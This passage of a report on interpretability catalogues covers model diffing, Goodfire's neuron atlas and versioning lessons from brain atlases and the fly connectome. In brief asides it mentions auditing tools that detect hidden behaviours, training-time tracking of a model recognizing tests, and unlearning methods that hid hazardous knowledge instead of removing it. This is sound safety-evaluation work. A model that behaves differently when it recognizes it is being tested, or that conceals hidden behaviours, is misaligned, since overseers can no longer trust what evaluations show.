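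Labels can also go out of date. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared versions of Pythia saved at different points in training. Some early features responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to whole grammatical categories. A label written for the early version could be too narrow for the later one even if the feature kept its number.

To look for new concepts, researchers use model diffing, which compares the insides of two models directly. The usual tool is a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once. Like the reference atlas, it has one shared list of strengths z and a decoder for each model, so every feature has an old vector and a new one. Their relative length indicates which model uses the feature:

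R = ‖d(new)‖ / (‖d(new)‖ + ‖d(old)‖)

If the new vector has length 3 and the old one length 1, R is 0.75. A value near 0.5 suggests that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that the update added it.

This measure can give false alarms. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a familiar concept can look new. Training the crosscoder may shrink the old model's vector to zero even though the old model uses the concept, or the old model may express the concept through a combination of other features. Crosscoders also tend to miss real differences, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than a feature that helps reconstruct only one.

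Jiralerspong and Bricken address the second problem by reserving some features for each model. In artificial data with known answers, this found more of the true differences but also more false ones. Most of the exclusive features in their real models had no meaningful effect on behaviour, so they recommend the method as a first screen. Their results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only four. The method also worked poorly in early tests that compared a base model with its own fine-tuned version, a case close to a routine update.

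*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is designed for that case and reserves features for the difference between the two versions' activations. It found the relevant change in all ten narrowly fine-tuned test models, while an earlier crosscoder variant succeeded on six. A commercial update usually changes many behaviours at once, so these results may overstate how well the method would work on one.

Companies already do some of this work internally. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing for Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, the safety report published with the model, to track how behaviour linked to recognizing tests emerged during training. A standard could require developers to make a similar comparison with each update, report the old dictionary's error on the new model, and include an exact version number in every atlas entry. Without the version number, a reader who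 found that a label failed on the current model could not tell whether it had always been wrong or was just outdated.

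## Goodfire's neuron atlas

A catalogue of features depends on a second model, called a dictionary, and retraining the dictionary can change the list. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the original model. In late 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons, and it published a neuron atlas online with its results. If Goodfire is right, developers could catalogue their models without training dictionaries.

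### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous hard-to-interpret neuron was in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so no single label seemed to fit. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. At OpenAI, where Cammarata then worked, a project to label neurons automatically found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

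The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Neuron 1 might then be active for cats, cars and opera. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, because if all four neurons are active, the input could contain the concepts for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those for 1–3 and 2–4. Which concepts share a neuron is arbitrary, so studying neuron 1 alone would reveal very little. Researchers turned to SAEs to recover the individual concepts.

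But superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when the model has enough neurons for all of them. A model could represent one concept by the sum of two neurons and another by their difference, and both neurons would then respond to both concepts.

### A new reading of InceptionV1

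Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published the essay in October 2026. It argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Another important piece of evidence was a circuit, or group of connected neurons, that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the model was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. If so, some later neuron should use the combination, but Cammarata now says none does.

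Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but by Cammarata's count, 99% to 100% are in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller models' neurons covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller model's neurons should mix more unrelated concepts, since the model has fewer neurons.

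This is the most persuasive part of the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. It is weaker evidence about language models, which presumably have to represent many more concepts than an image classifier.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated. But a long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so the explanation is much more convincing when researchers have watched the neuron change during training, as Cammarata has done for some neurons.

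The essay's evidence on language models comes from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

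The auditing tool wrongly attributed extra functions to some neurons. For example, the *Titanic* neuron was often active because the next word was going to be "boat", but the tool examined only earlier text. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

### Goodfire's tests on a language model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) provides more detailed evidence from a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. The lead author, Curt Tigges, was previously on Neuronpedia's team.

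Each neuron in this model has three lists of weights: g, u and w. The first two determine its activation a from the incoming numbers x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values close to zero, so g acts as a gate. For example, if u·x is −2, a is about −7.9 when g·x is 4 but only 0.14 when g·x is −4. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream.

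Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of these activations the model needs. For each token, a layer uses a few of its experts, which together have 4,096 neurons. When the team kept the 320 strongest activations and set the rest (92.2%) to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that an atlas can focus on strong activations.

The result looks less impressive when the count includes the shared expert, a set of neurons that every token uses, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, and that 12% would have been enough if the selection had covered all of them.

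inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the largest model, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer. Gemma Scope 2's denser dictionaries average about 100 active features at each position they cover, so an auditor trying to explain a single token would have far more neurons than features to consider. The comparison is loose, because Google did not hold its dictionaries to the same limit on loss.

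Tigges and colleagues next asked how many uses each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons used the result, then clustered these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Grouping by circuit makes sense because passages on different subjects can require the same computation. But clustering can make almost anything look tidy, so the paper includes baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. If random directions also had only a few modes each, the tidiness would come from the method. The evidence for neurons is therefore how much better they do than the random directions. An atlas standard could require a similar comparison for features.

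AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions after running experiments, and the team evaluated them with four tests: detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis.

In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text, which is easy because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

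Mode classification tests whether a description can distinguish a neuron's different uses. For example, a label for the Colorado neuron that mentioned only Colorado could do well at detection and still miss the tornadoes.

The simulation test is the most informative. The team disabled a neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then substituted activations that a language model had guessed from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Unlike ordinary simulation scoring, this test can show whether errors in the guesses affect the model.

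In the input synthesis test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture something that activates the neurons, though a description might also pass this test if it covered only one of the kinds of text that activate a neuron.

The team found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in roughly the top or bottom 3%, which is also where the descriptions are most precise. Like the label for Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, these descriptions are more useful for steering a model than for triggering alarms.

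### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They used the Jacobian lens to translate neurons' output vectors into words. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 2760 of layer 28 is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" both times. An existing automatically generated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

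Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. Someone who searched a neuron atlas for a dangerous piece of knowledge would probably find related entries, but no single entry for the knowledge itself.

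A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had done worse than ordinary probes in Google DeepMind's tests. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

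The second post also describes a use that needs no dictionary. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A regulator would want to know this if a developer said it had removed such knowledge from a model.

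### The objections

Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who praised Cammarata's essay. But according to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argued that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the overall picture.

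These criticisms came before Goodfire's technical paper, which partly answers Potts by testing the idea on a language model. Hilton's objection still stands. Even if most neurons have one main function, researchers could understand almost nothing about how a model works, because a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain what the neurons do together. Even the small model Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, which form about 98 billion possible pairs.

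Cammarata has since said that some people took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that combinations matter. In one example, the researchers removed all the MLP computation in six layers except for a group of six neurons and four that are always on, and the model's prediction was largely preserved. But many prompts remained unexplained, possibly because the model uses too many neurons on them. An atlas with one entry per neuron would need extra entries for groups of neurons that work together.

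Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, individual neurons line up with concepts if a network has enough neurons, but concepts spread over several neurons if it has too few. Nobody knows which case applies to a frontier model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the early image model AlexNet gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's point about outdated architectures may apply to it too.

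Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Goodfire has held talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire also assesses models inside OpenAI. However, it previously backed the rival approach, and its *understanding and steering llama 3* describes a system built on SAE features. A study by outsiders would be the best check on the 90% estimate, and inneratom-ai plans to run one.

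### Neuron numbers in a standard

The model's weights fix each neuron's layer and number, so two catalogues of the same model share identifiers. The *Neuron Persona Library*, for example, covers every neuron in Qwen3-8B and records how the model answers "Who are you?" when that neuron's activation is raised or lowered. The model said it was a smallpox virus when the activation of neuron 271 in layer 7 was raised. Anyone with another catalogue of Qwen3-8B can look up the same neuron and compare the entries. With two SAE dictionaries, they would first have to look for a matching feature, which might not exist.

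A regulator could also check whether a neuron catalogue was complete, because the model's architecture determines how many neurons there should be, whereas nobody knows the right number of features. But a complete catalogue would reveal how many layers a closed model has and how wide they are, which its developer may not want to disclose. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude 3 Sonnet's size secret. A neuron catalogue would also leave out the attention heads, for which Gemma Scope 2 has separate dictionaries.

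Shared numbers don't make the labels reliable. A language model wrote the labels in the *Neuron Persona Library*, and no person has checked them. A neuron's apparent role also depends on the prompts researchers use to study it, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A standard would therefore have to specify the text and the range of activations that each label covers. It should also require separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, and a field for what the neuron adds to the output, which would have revealed the "John" neuron's function.

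Neuron numbers can stay valid after some updates. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons learned earlier, so a developer could keep the old entries and report which neurons had changed. This wouldn't work for a model trained from scratch, where neuron 271 of layer 7 would have no connection to the neuron with that number in the old model. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, because a developer could swap two neurons along with all their weights without changing the model's behavior. To compare neurons in Claude and GPT, a regulator would have to match them by what activates them and what they do, or attach both models to a shared atlas like Wu and Che's.

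## From one brain to a common framework: how brain atlases handle individuals and versions

Brain researchers have spent decades on two problems that public catalogues of model features would also face. No two brains have the same shape, so a location in one has to be mapped to the matching location in another. Atlases also change, and a finding recorded with an old edition may mean something different in a new one. Researchers developed solutions in stages, starting with an atlas of one person's brain.

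### The Talairach atlas

In 1988, Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux published an atlas of the human brain with its own coordinate system. The origin is the anterior commissure, a bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres, and the line from there to the posterior commissure orients the axes. A researcher lines up a patient's scan with these landmarks, rescales it to the atlas's dimensions, and reports any location as three distances in millimetres. This let laboratories compare their results, and the atlas became the standard in early brain imaging.

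Talairach and Tournoux based their atlas on the brain of a 60-year-old woman, and the labelled sections came from only one hemisphere. According to *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, they did not examine the tissue under a microscope, although the atlas marks Brodmann areas, which anatomists define by the arrangement of cells. They placed these labels by comparing the brain with Brodmann's illustrations by eye, and they drew no exact borders. Other researchers later traced the atlas by hand to create an online tool, the Talairach Daemon, which could easily make the labels seem more precise than they were.

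Talairach and Tournoux had warned in their foreword that their method was "valid with precision only for the brain under consideration". *Whole Brain Magnetic Resonance Image Atlases* quotes this warning and suggests that many users may not know of it. *Toward a Common Terminology for the Gyri and Sulci* notes that the atlas turned out to be rather inaccurate for deciding which cell-defined area was active in a scan. The atlas also had internal errors. The anterior commissure is supposed to be the origin of the coordinate system, but *A Brief History of Stereotactic Atlases* points out that the plate through the origin doesn't show it.

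Even good coordinates can fail if people's brains differ enough. *How accurate are coordinate systems being used for transcranial magnetic stimulation?* compared ways of aiming a magnetic coil at a chosen spot in the brain. Stimulation had weaker effects when aimed with a group's Talairach coordinates than when aimed with each person's own scan.

### Several templates called "MNI"

The Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) replaced the single brain with an average. *Perspectives on Optimized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation* describes how MNI researchers took MRI scans of 250 people and scaled them to match hand-marked landmarks to their positions in the Talairach atlas. They averaged these scans, automatically fitted another 55 to that average, and then averaged all 305 to make the template MNI305. The people scanned had an average age of 23, but the template's overall frame still came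 from the 60-year-old woman in the Talairach atlas, because the landmarks had been matched to her brain.

Researchers call the fitting step registration. Piluso, Verasztó and colleagues (2025), in *An extended and improved CCFv3 annotation and Nissl atlas*, describe its aim as finding the transformation that brings corresponding points in two images as close together as possible. A linear registration has the form

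y = A·x + t

where x is a point in one person's scan, y is its position in the template, A rotates and rescales the brain, and t shifts it. The version used for several MNI templates has nine adjustable numbers, three each for rotation, scaling and shift. This is enough to match the size and orientation of two brains, but not their individual folds. A nonlinear registration can also bend the image:

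y = x + u(x)

Here u(x) gives each point its own displacement, and together the displacements form a deformation field. The software normally keeps the field smooth, so that neighboring points in the scan remain neighbors in the template.

MNI made templates of both kinds, and software packages adopted different ones. *TemplateFlow* (Ciric, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) lists what "MNI space" has meant in three widely used packages.

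| Software | Template behind the name "MNI" |
|---|---|
| SPM96 and earlier | Colin27, one person scanned 27 times |
| SPM99 and later | Linear or nonlinear averages of 152 people |
| FSL | A template outside MNI's official collection |
| FreeSurfer | A variation of the average of 305 people |

A location given in "MNI space" is ambiguous unless the paper names the template, and *neuromaps* notes that the MNI templates differ enough to affect later analyses. "Talairach space" had become just as vague. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* asks researchers to name the exact template and the registration method, because different software can put the same structure in different places even with the same template.

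Converting between the two systems added another source of error because there was more than one formula. *Structural brain changes in first episode Schizophrenia compared with Fronto-Temporal Lobar Degeneration* combined coordinates from many earlier studies. Some of those studies had converted MNI coordinates to Talairach coordinates with one formula, so the researchers had to reverse the conversion and redo it with another. They could do this only because they knew which formula the studies had used.

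Errors in an atlas can look like discoveries about the brain. *Group-Level Ranking-Based Hubness Analysis of Human Brain Connectome Reveals Significant Interhemispheric Asymmetry* traced an initial finding of a marked difference between the networks of the two hemispheres to an atlas whose coordinates were shifted slightly to one side, which put parts of the left hemisphere in the right. *Incorrect ICBM-DTI-81 atlas orientation and white matter labels* reports a more serious error in the 2010 edition of a white-matter atlas, where some labels were attached to the wrong structures, so studies that relied on them were probably affected.

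### The average of 1,675 mice

Older mouse atlases often came from a single male animal, according to *Developmental mouse brain common coordinate framework*. *The Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes the third version of the Allen Institute for Brain Science's framework, CCFv3, which averages the brains of 1,675 young adult mice of one laboratory strain. It divides the brain into voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 micrometres wide.

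The microscope imaged each brain only once every 100 micrometres, but the starting position varied slightly between mice, so together the images filled the gaps. The team added a mirror image of every brain to make the template symmetrical. They then aligned all the brains to a starting template, averaged them, and calculated the average deformation the alignment required. Applying the inverse of that deformation to the average gave the next template, and they repeated the cycle until the result stopped changing much. Some structures, such as the patches of cortex that correspond to individual whiskers, are easier to see in the average than in any one mouse.

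The template's size still reflects its starting point. Its volume is about 506 cubic millimetres, while the mice's brains averaged 435. The team had matched the first version to the size of a single older specimen so that existing coordinates and software would keep working, and CCFv3 inherited that size. The preserved brains had shrunk, so the template happens to be close to the size of a living mouse's brain. Still, volumes measured directly on it would be misleading for the mice used to make it.

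To draw the regions, anatomists compared the template with other evidence, including stained tissue, gene activity and the paths of nerve fibres. They outlined each structure from three directions. Illustrators filled in and smoothed the shapes, and the team then fixed gaps and overlaps. The team gave voxels that fell between known structures the name of the larger region around them, such as "Hypothalamus". Wang and colleagues list the datasets behind each structure, and users can view many of these datasets beside the borders.

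The borders still depend on judgment. When the evidence conflicted slightly, the anatomists checked its quality and consulted other atlases before choosing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically check the finished regions against individual brains. A feature catalogue has the same weakness if its publisher links every label to examples but doesn't test the labels on new text.

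### What changed between versions

| Version | Structures | Voxel width | Source of the borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFv1 | About 200, in one hemisphere | 200 micrometres | Atlas of one specimen |
| CCFv2 | 860 | 100 micrometres | Atlas of one specimen |
| CCFv3 | 658 | 10 micrometres | Drawn in 3D on the average template |

The newest version has fewer structures than the one before, partly because drawing them in three dimensions took so much work, but it also added some. The interpeduncular nucleus, a small structure in the midbrain, was undivided in the institute's older atlas and now has eight parts. The team split the fibres beneath the cortex into two bundles after noticing that fibres between the hemispheres run below those coming from the thalamus. A researcher who had recorded a result for the old, larger bundle could not tell from the name alone which new bundle the result belonged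 to.

Piluso and colleagues had to match the two versions region by region. CCFv3 had 14% fewer grey-matter regions than CCFv2, and only 527 of the smallest regions were directly comparable. For the rest, they moved up the hierarchy until they found a larger region that both versions contained. CCFv3 had also dropped two layers of the cerebellum, which Piluso and colleagues restored in their own extended atlas.

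Researchers may still need to convert to and from an old atlas version after it has been officially replaced. The Allen Institute (2017) stated that CCFv3 completely replaced its predecessor. But according to Piluso and colleagues, researchers with conventionally stained tissue often prefer the older reference images, which look more like their own sections. These researchers then need the newer borders on the older images, and the institute's alignment between the two versions has significant errors, including in the hippocampus.

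Atlases also use different names for brain regions. One major mouse atlas calls the primary visual cortex V1, while the Allen framework calls it VISp. A table of equivalent names easily fixes this, as long as both names cover the same tissue.

### Julich-Brain and its probability maps

An average template gives everyone the same coordinates, but it doesn't show how much people differ at each location. Julich-Brain, an atlas that Katrin Amunts and colleagues presented in 2020, shows this variation. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *A centerpiece of EBRAINS’ human brain atlas is presented in “Science”* (2020) describes close to 250 areas, each based on ten brains. Experts spent more than 25 years on the project and used over 24,000 thin tissue sections to find the borders between areas.

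The researchers map an area in each brain separately, then register all ten maps to a common template. For each voxel v, they calculate

p(v) = number of brains in which v belongs to the area / 10

They also make a simpler map that assigns each voxel to its most probable area, as *Cytoarchitecture, intersubject variability, and 3D mapping of four new areas* explains. The table shows how this might work for three voxels near the border between areas A and B. The numbers are counts of brains.

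| Voxel | Area A | Area B | Not yet mapped | Label on the simpler map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | A |

All three voxels are labeled A, but with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 40%. Ten brains are too few to settle the label at voxel 2, which would have been B if the voxel had belonged to B instead of A in just one of them.

Suppose the next release adds an area, C, which covers voxel 3 in all five brains where that voxel was unmapped. C then has a probability of 50% there, so the label changes from A to C, even though nobody has redrawn A. A dataset note in an EBRAINS code repository warns that adding new structures may slightly alter earlier data. EBRAINS is the European research infrastructure that hosts Julich-Brain.

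Forschungszentrum Jülich reports particularly large differences between people's brains in Broca's region, which is involved in language, and much smaller ones in the primary visual area. Readers can therefore trust labels more in some parts of the atlas than in others, and the probability maps show where.

### Current releases and their versioning rules

Julich-Brain has numbered releases. Version 2.9, from August 2021, contained 148 maps, according to EBRAINS's *Complete data package of Julich-Brain Atlas released*. Version 3.1, from June 2024, added 52 maps and had a total of 227 areas, according to EBRAINS's *New release of the Julich-Brain Atlas adds 52 new maps*. Dickscheid, Gui and colleagues (2026) say in *Siibra* that updates with new areas now appear once or twice a year, and that mapping one area takes a scientist about a year.

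They also describe software that uses precalculated deformation fields to convert locations between reference brains. The expected accuracy at each location depends on how much the software has to deform the brain there. If a user selects an area that has no map in the other reference brain, the viewer drops the selection, notifies the user and shows the region as uncharted. This is better than returning the nearest area, which a user could mistake for a real match.

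The Allen framework's version number is less informative, because several editions share the name CCFv3. The 2017 white paper lists 662 structures. The Allen Institute's *Allen Mouse Common Coordinate Framework (2020 version)* has 687, not counting the background, and its *Atlas Primer* gives 1,327, probably because it includes larger groupings as well as the areas drawn. *DeMBA* describes a 2022 edition as more detailed than the 2017 one in the hippocampus and olfactory bulb.

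The 2020 version moved the coordinate origin to the anterior commissure, according to the Allen Institute's *Mouse* page. The same three coordinates can therefore refer to different places in two editions of "CCFv3". The institute's identifiers prevent some of this confusion by recording the year of the borders separately from the year of the names, so a single area can combine borders from 2020 with a name from 2017. Users can also identify the exact edition they used, as Cell Locator's *Reference Atlases* does by specifying the folder for the 2017 edition and a checksum, a string calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered it.

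A rat brain atlas on NITRC, a repository for brain-imaging resources, has an unusually clear change log. It lists every structure in seven versions, from 1 to 4.01, and marks each as new, unchanged, revised or replaced. Version 4 replaced the entry for the striatum and introduced separate ones for the caudate putamen and parts of the nucleus accumbens. It also gave one division of the medial geniculate body, a relay for hearing, a new number while keeping its name, so someone who searched by name rather than number might miss the replacement.

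*AtOM, an ontology model to standardize use of brain atlases* notes that detailed versioning is not yet common practice for all atlases, which makes their versions hard to compare. Ciric and colleagues built a shared archive to address this problem for templates. The archive gives each template a permanent identifier, tracks changes to every file, and supplies transformations between templates.

### What a model catalogue could copy

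A developer could start by describing the reference population behind its catalogue. For a brain template, that description covers the number, age, sex and strain of the animals, as in the table accompanying *An MRI template of the female C57Bl/6N mouse brain*. For a feature catalogue, the developer would list the exact model, the text used to train the dictionary, the text that supplied the examples, and the number of training runs. If it used a shared atlas like Wu and Che's, it would also list the panel of models. Ciric and colleagues warn that an unsuitable template can bias measurements and produce incorrect results. The Claude 3 Sonnet browser carried a similar risk because its examples contained no conversations with users.

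Developers could also copy the probability maps by reporting how often a feature reappears when they retrain the dictionary, such as "found in 9 of 10 runs". But ten dictionaries for one model are more like ten attempts to map the same brain than maps of ten different people. They show how reliable the method is, not whether another model has the feature.

Each entry needs separate version identifiers for the model, the dictionary and the label. Neuronpedia's identifiers already include the first two but not the label, which a language model could rewrite without anyone retraining the dictionary. A change log like the rat atlas's would show which of the three had changed, and developers should never reuse a retired feature's number.

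A conversion table between versions would be harder to make. Even between two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model, some old features will match several new ones, as Anthropic's San Francisco feature did, and others will match none. The table should allow for both and include a similarity score for every match. Brain researchers can often use a larger region when a small one has no counterpart, but feature dictionaries have no agreed hierarchy that would allow this.

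Having many versions also makes it easier to choose a flattering one. Ciric and colleagues warn that a researcher could try several templates and report only the one that gave the desired result. Their archive makes honest reporting easier but can't enforce it. A standard for model catalogues could require developers to choose a dictionary before running an evaluation, or to report the results for every dictionary.

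### Where the comparison with brains fails

Registration works because brains of the same species share an anatomy. Most of the mice in the Allen sample had brain volumes within about 11% of the average and the same major structures in much the same arrangement. In fruit flies, researchers can even match cell types between individuals. Registration software therefore starts with two objects that already correspond closely and mostly makes small adjustments.

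Two separately trained models need not correspond in this way, and may not even represent the same concepts. Researchers also have no landmark like the anterior commissure that they know in advance will be present in both models, so they have to infer the correspondence from how the models respond to the same text.

Wu and Che's shared atlas does this with a linear map, which fitted Qwen badly when Qwen was not in the panel. A more flexible map would probably fit better but could be harder to interpret. In a brain, smoothness limits how far the software can distort the anatomy to force a match. But a sufficiently flexible map between two models could compute a concept that the second model doesn't represent, making the concept appear shared.

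Models still have some things in common, as the overlap in *One Adapter Pair per Model* showed. But researchers have to measure the overlap for each new pair of models, whereas an anatomist can assume that the next mouse will have a hippocampus.

Ciric and colleagues say it is unclear how far researchers can use a mouse template for rat brains. Comparing models from two companies may be at least as hard. A model and its fine-tuned successor are more like two mice, since the second starts with the first one's weights. Requiring conversion tables is therefore realistic for routine updates, but perhaps not for models trained from scratch.

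## The fly connectome and the 70-team brain scan study: testing reproducibility

A common framework lets two laboratories agree on where something is in the brain, but it doesn't show whether a finding will hold up in another brain or another analysis. Researchers mapping the fruit fly brain tested reproducibility across brains by checking the cell types proposed from one fly against a second fly. The organizers of a brain-scan study tested it across analyses by giving one dataset to 70 teams and comparing their conclusions.

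### How FlyWire mapped a fly brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses, or connections, between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) classifies 96.4% of those neurons into 8,453 types.

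Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, but it sometimes joined separate cells or split one cell into pieces. People corrected these errors through FlyWire, an online project open to any fruit fly researcher. At first, scientists mostly proofread the neurons they were studying. Paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest, with help from volunteers who had played Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons. New proofreaders practised on a copy of the data before they could change the real map. The version published in 2024 took 3,013,513 edits. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that each edit took 79 seconds, which adds up to about 33 years of full-time work for one person.

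To measure accuracy, expert proofreaders rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons. The organizers mixed these with neurons that looked suspicious, so the experts didn't know which ones were part of the measurement. The original reconstructions scored 99.2% against the corrected ones. That score measures the neurons' shapes, and the connections are much less complete. Only 44.7% of the receiving ends of synapses belong to a proofread neuron, because many fine twigs remain unattached.

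Letting many people use the map early also exposed an error that the accuracy score would have missed. Community members noticed that neurons in an asymmetrical part of the brain were on the wrong side, and the original images turned out to be mirror-reversed. The team corrected the left and right labels but could not flip the images.

### Citing a map that keeps changing

Proofreading continues after publication, so a neuron's outline, connections and identifier can change. *CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that FlyWire uses to handle these changes. The software attaches each label to a point in the tissue instead of to a cell. When someone splits or merges cells, it looks up which cell now contains that point. It also tracks the history of edits, so users can query the map as it stood at any earlier time.

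Researchers usually cite a frozen snapshot of the connectome in published work. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used version 630, which has 127,978 neurons, although version 783, with all 139,255, was available by the time the paper came out. The researchers did not expect the missing neurons, mostly light-sensing cells, to change their results much. Both snapshots are still online, so anyone can check this by repeating the analysis on version 783.

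A public catalogue can also show on the page which snapshot of the data it describes. Reiser Lab's *Male CNS* (2026), which covers a newer connectome of a male fly, gives the dataset's version, a code for its exact state and the minute the lab generated the pages. If a model catalogue lacked this record, a critic who found a bad label in March might be unable to prove in June that it had existed.

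### The cell types that could not be found again

Before FlyWire, the main map of the adult fly brain was the hemibrain, which covers about half the brain of a different female fly. Its makers grouped the neurons into 5,235 types, mainly by shape. About 90% of the types were new, so the evidence for them came from one side of one animal's brain. Schlegel and colleagues treated each type as a prediction that a matching group of neurons would exist on both sides of the FlyWire brain.

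| Result in the second fly | Hemibrain types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found again unambiguously | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting types | 664 | 13% |
| Not found again | 1,651 | 32% |

Schlegel and colleagues estimate that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. However, the way the hemibrain team had divided similar neurons into types often did not recur. This was sometimes because the edge of the hemibrain cuts off parts of neurons, but that does not seem to be the main reason.

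The finest distinctions between cell types were the least reproducible. The hemibrain team had used connections to split some types further, and Schlegel and colleagues found only 14% of the resulting 640 types again. They left these 640 out of the 5,235, so the table makes reproducibility look somewhat better than it was.

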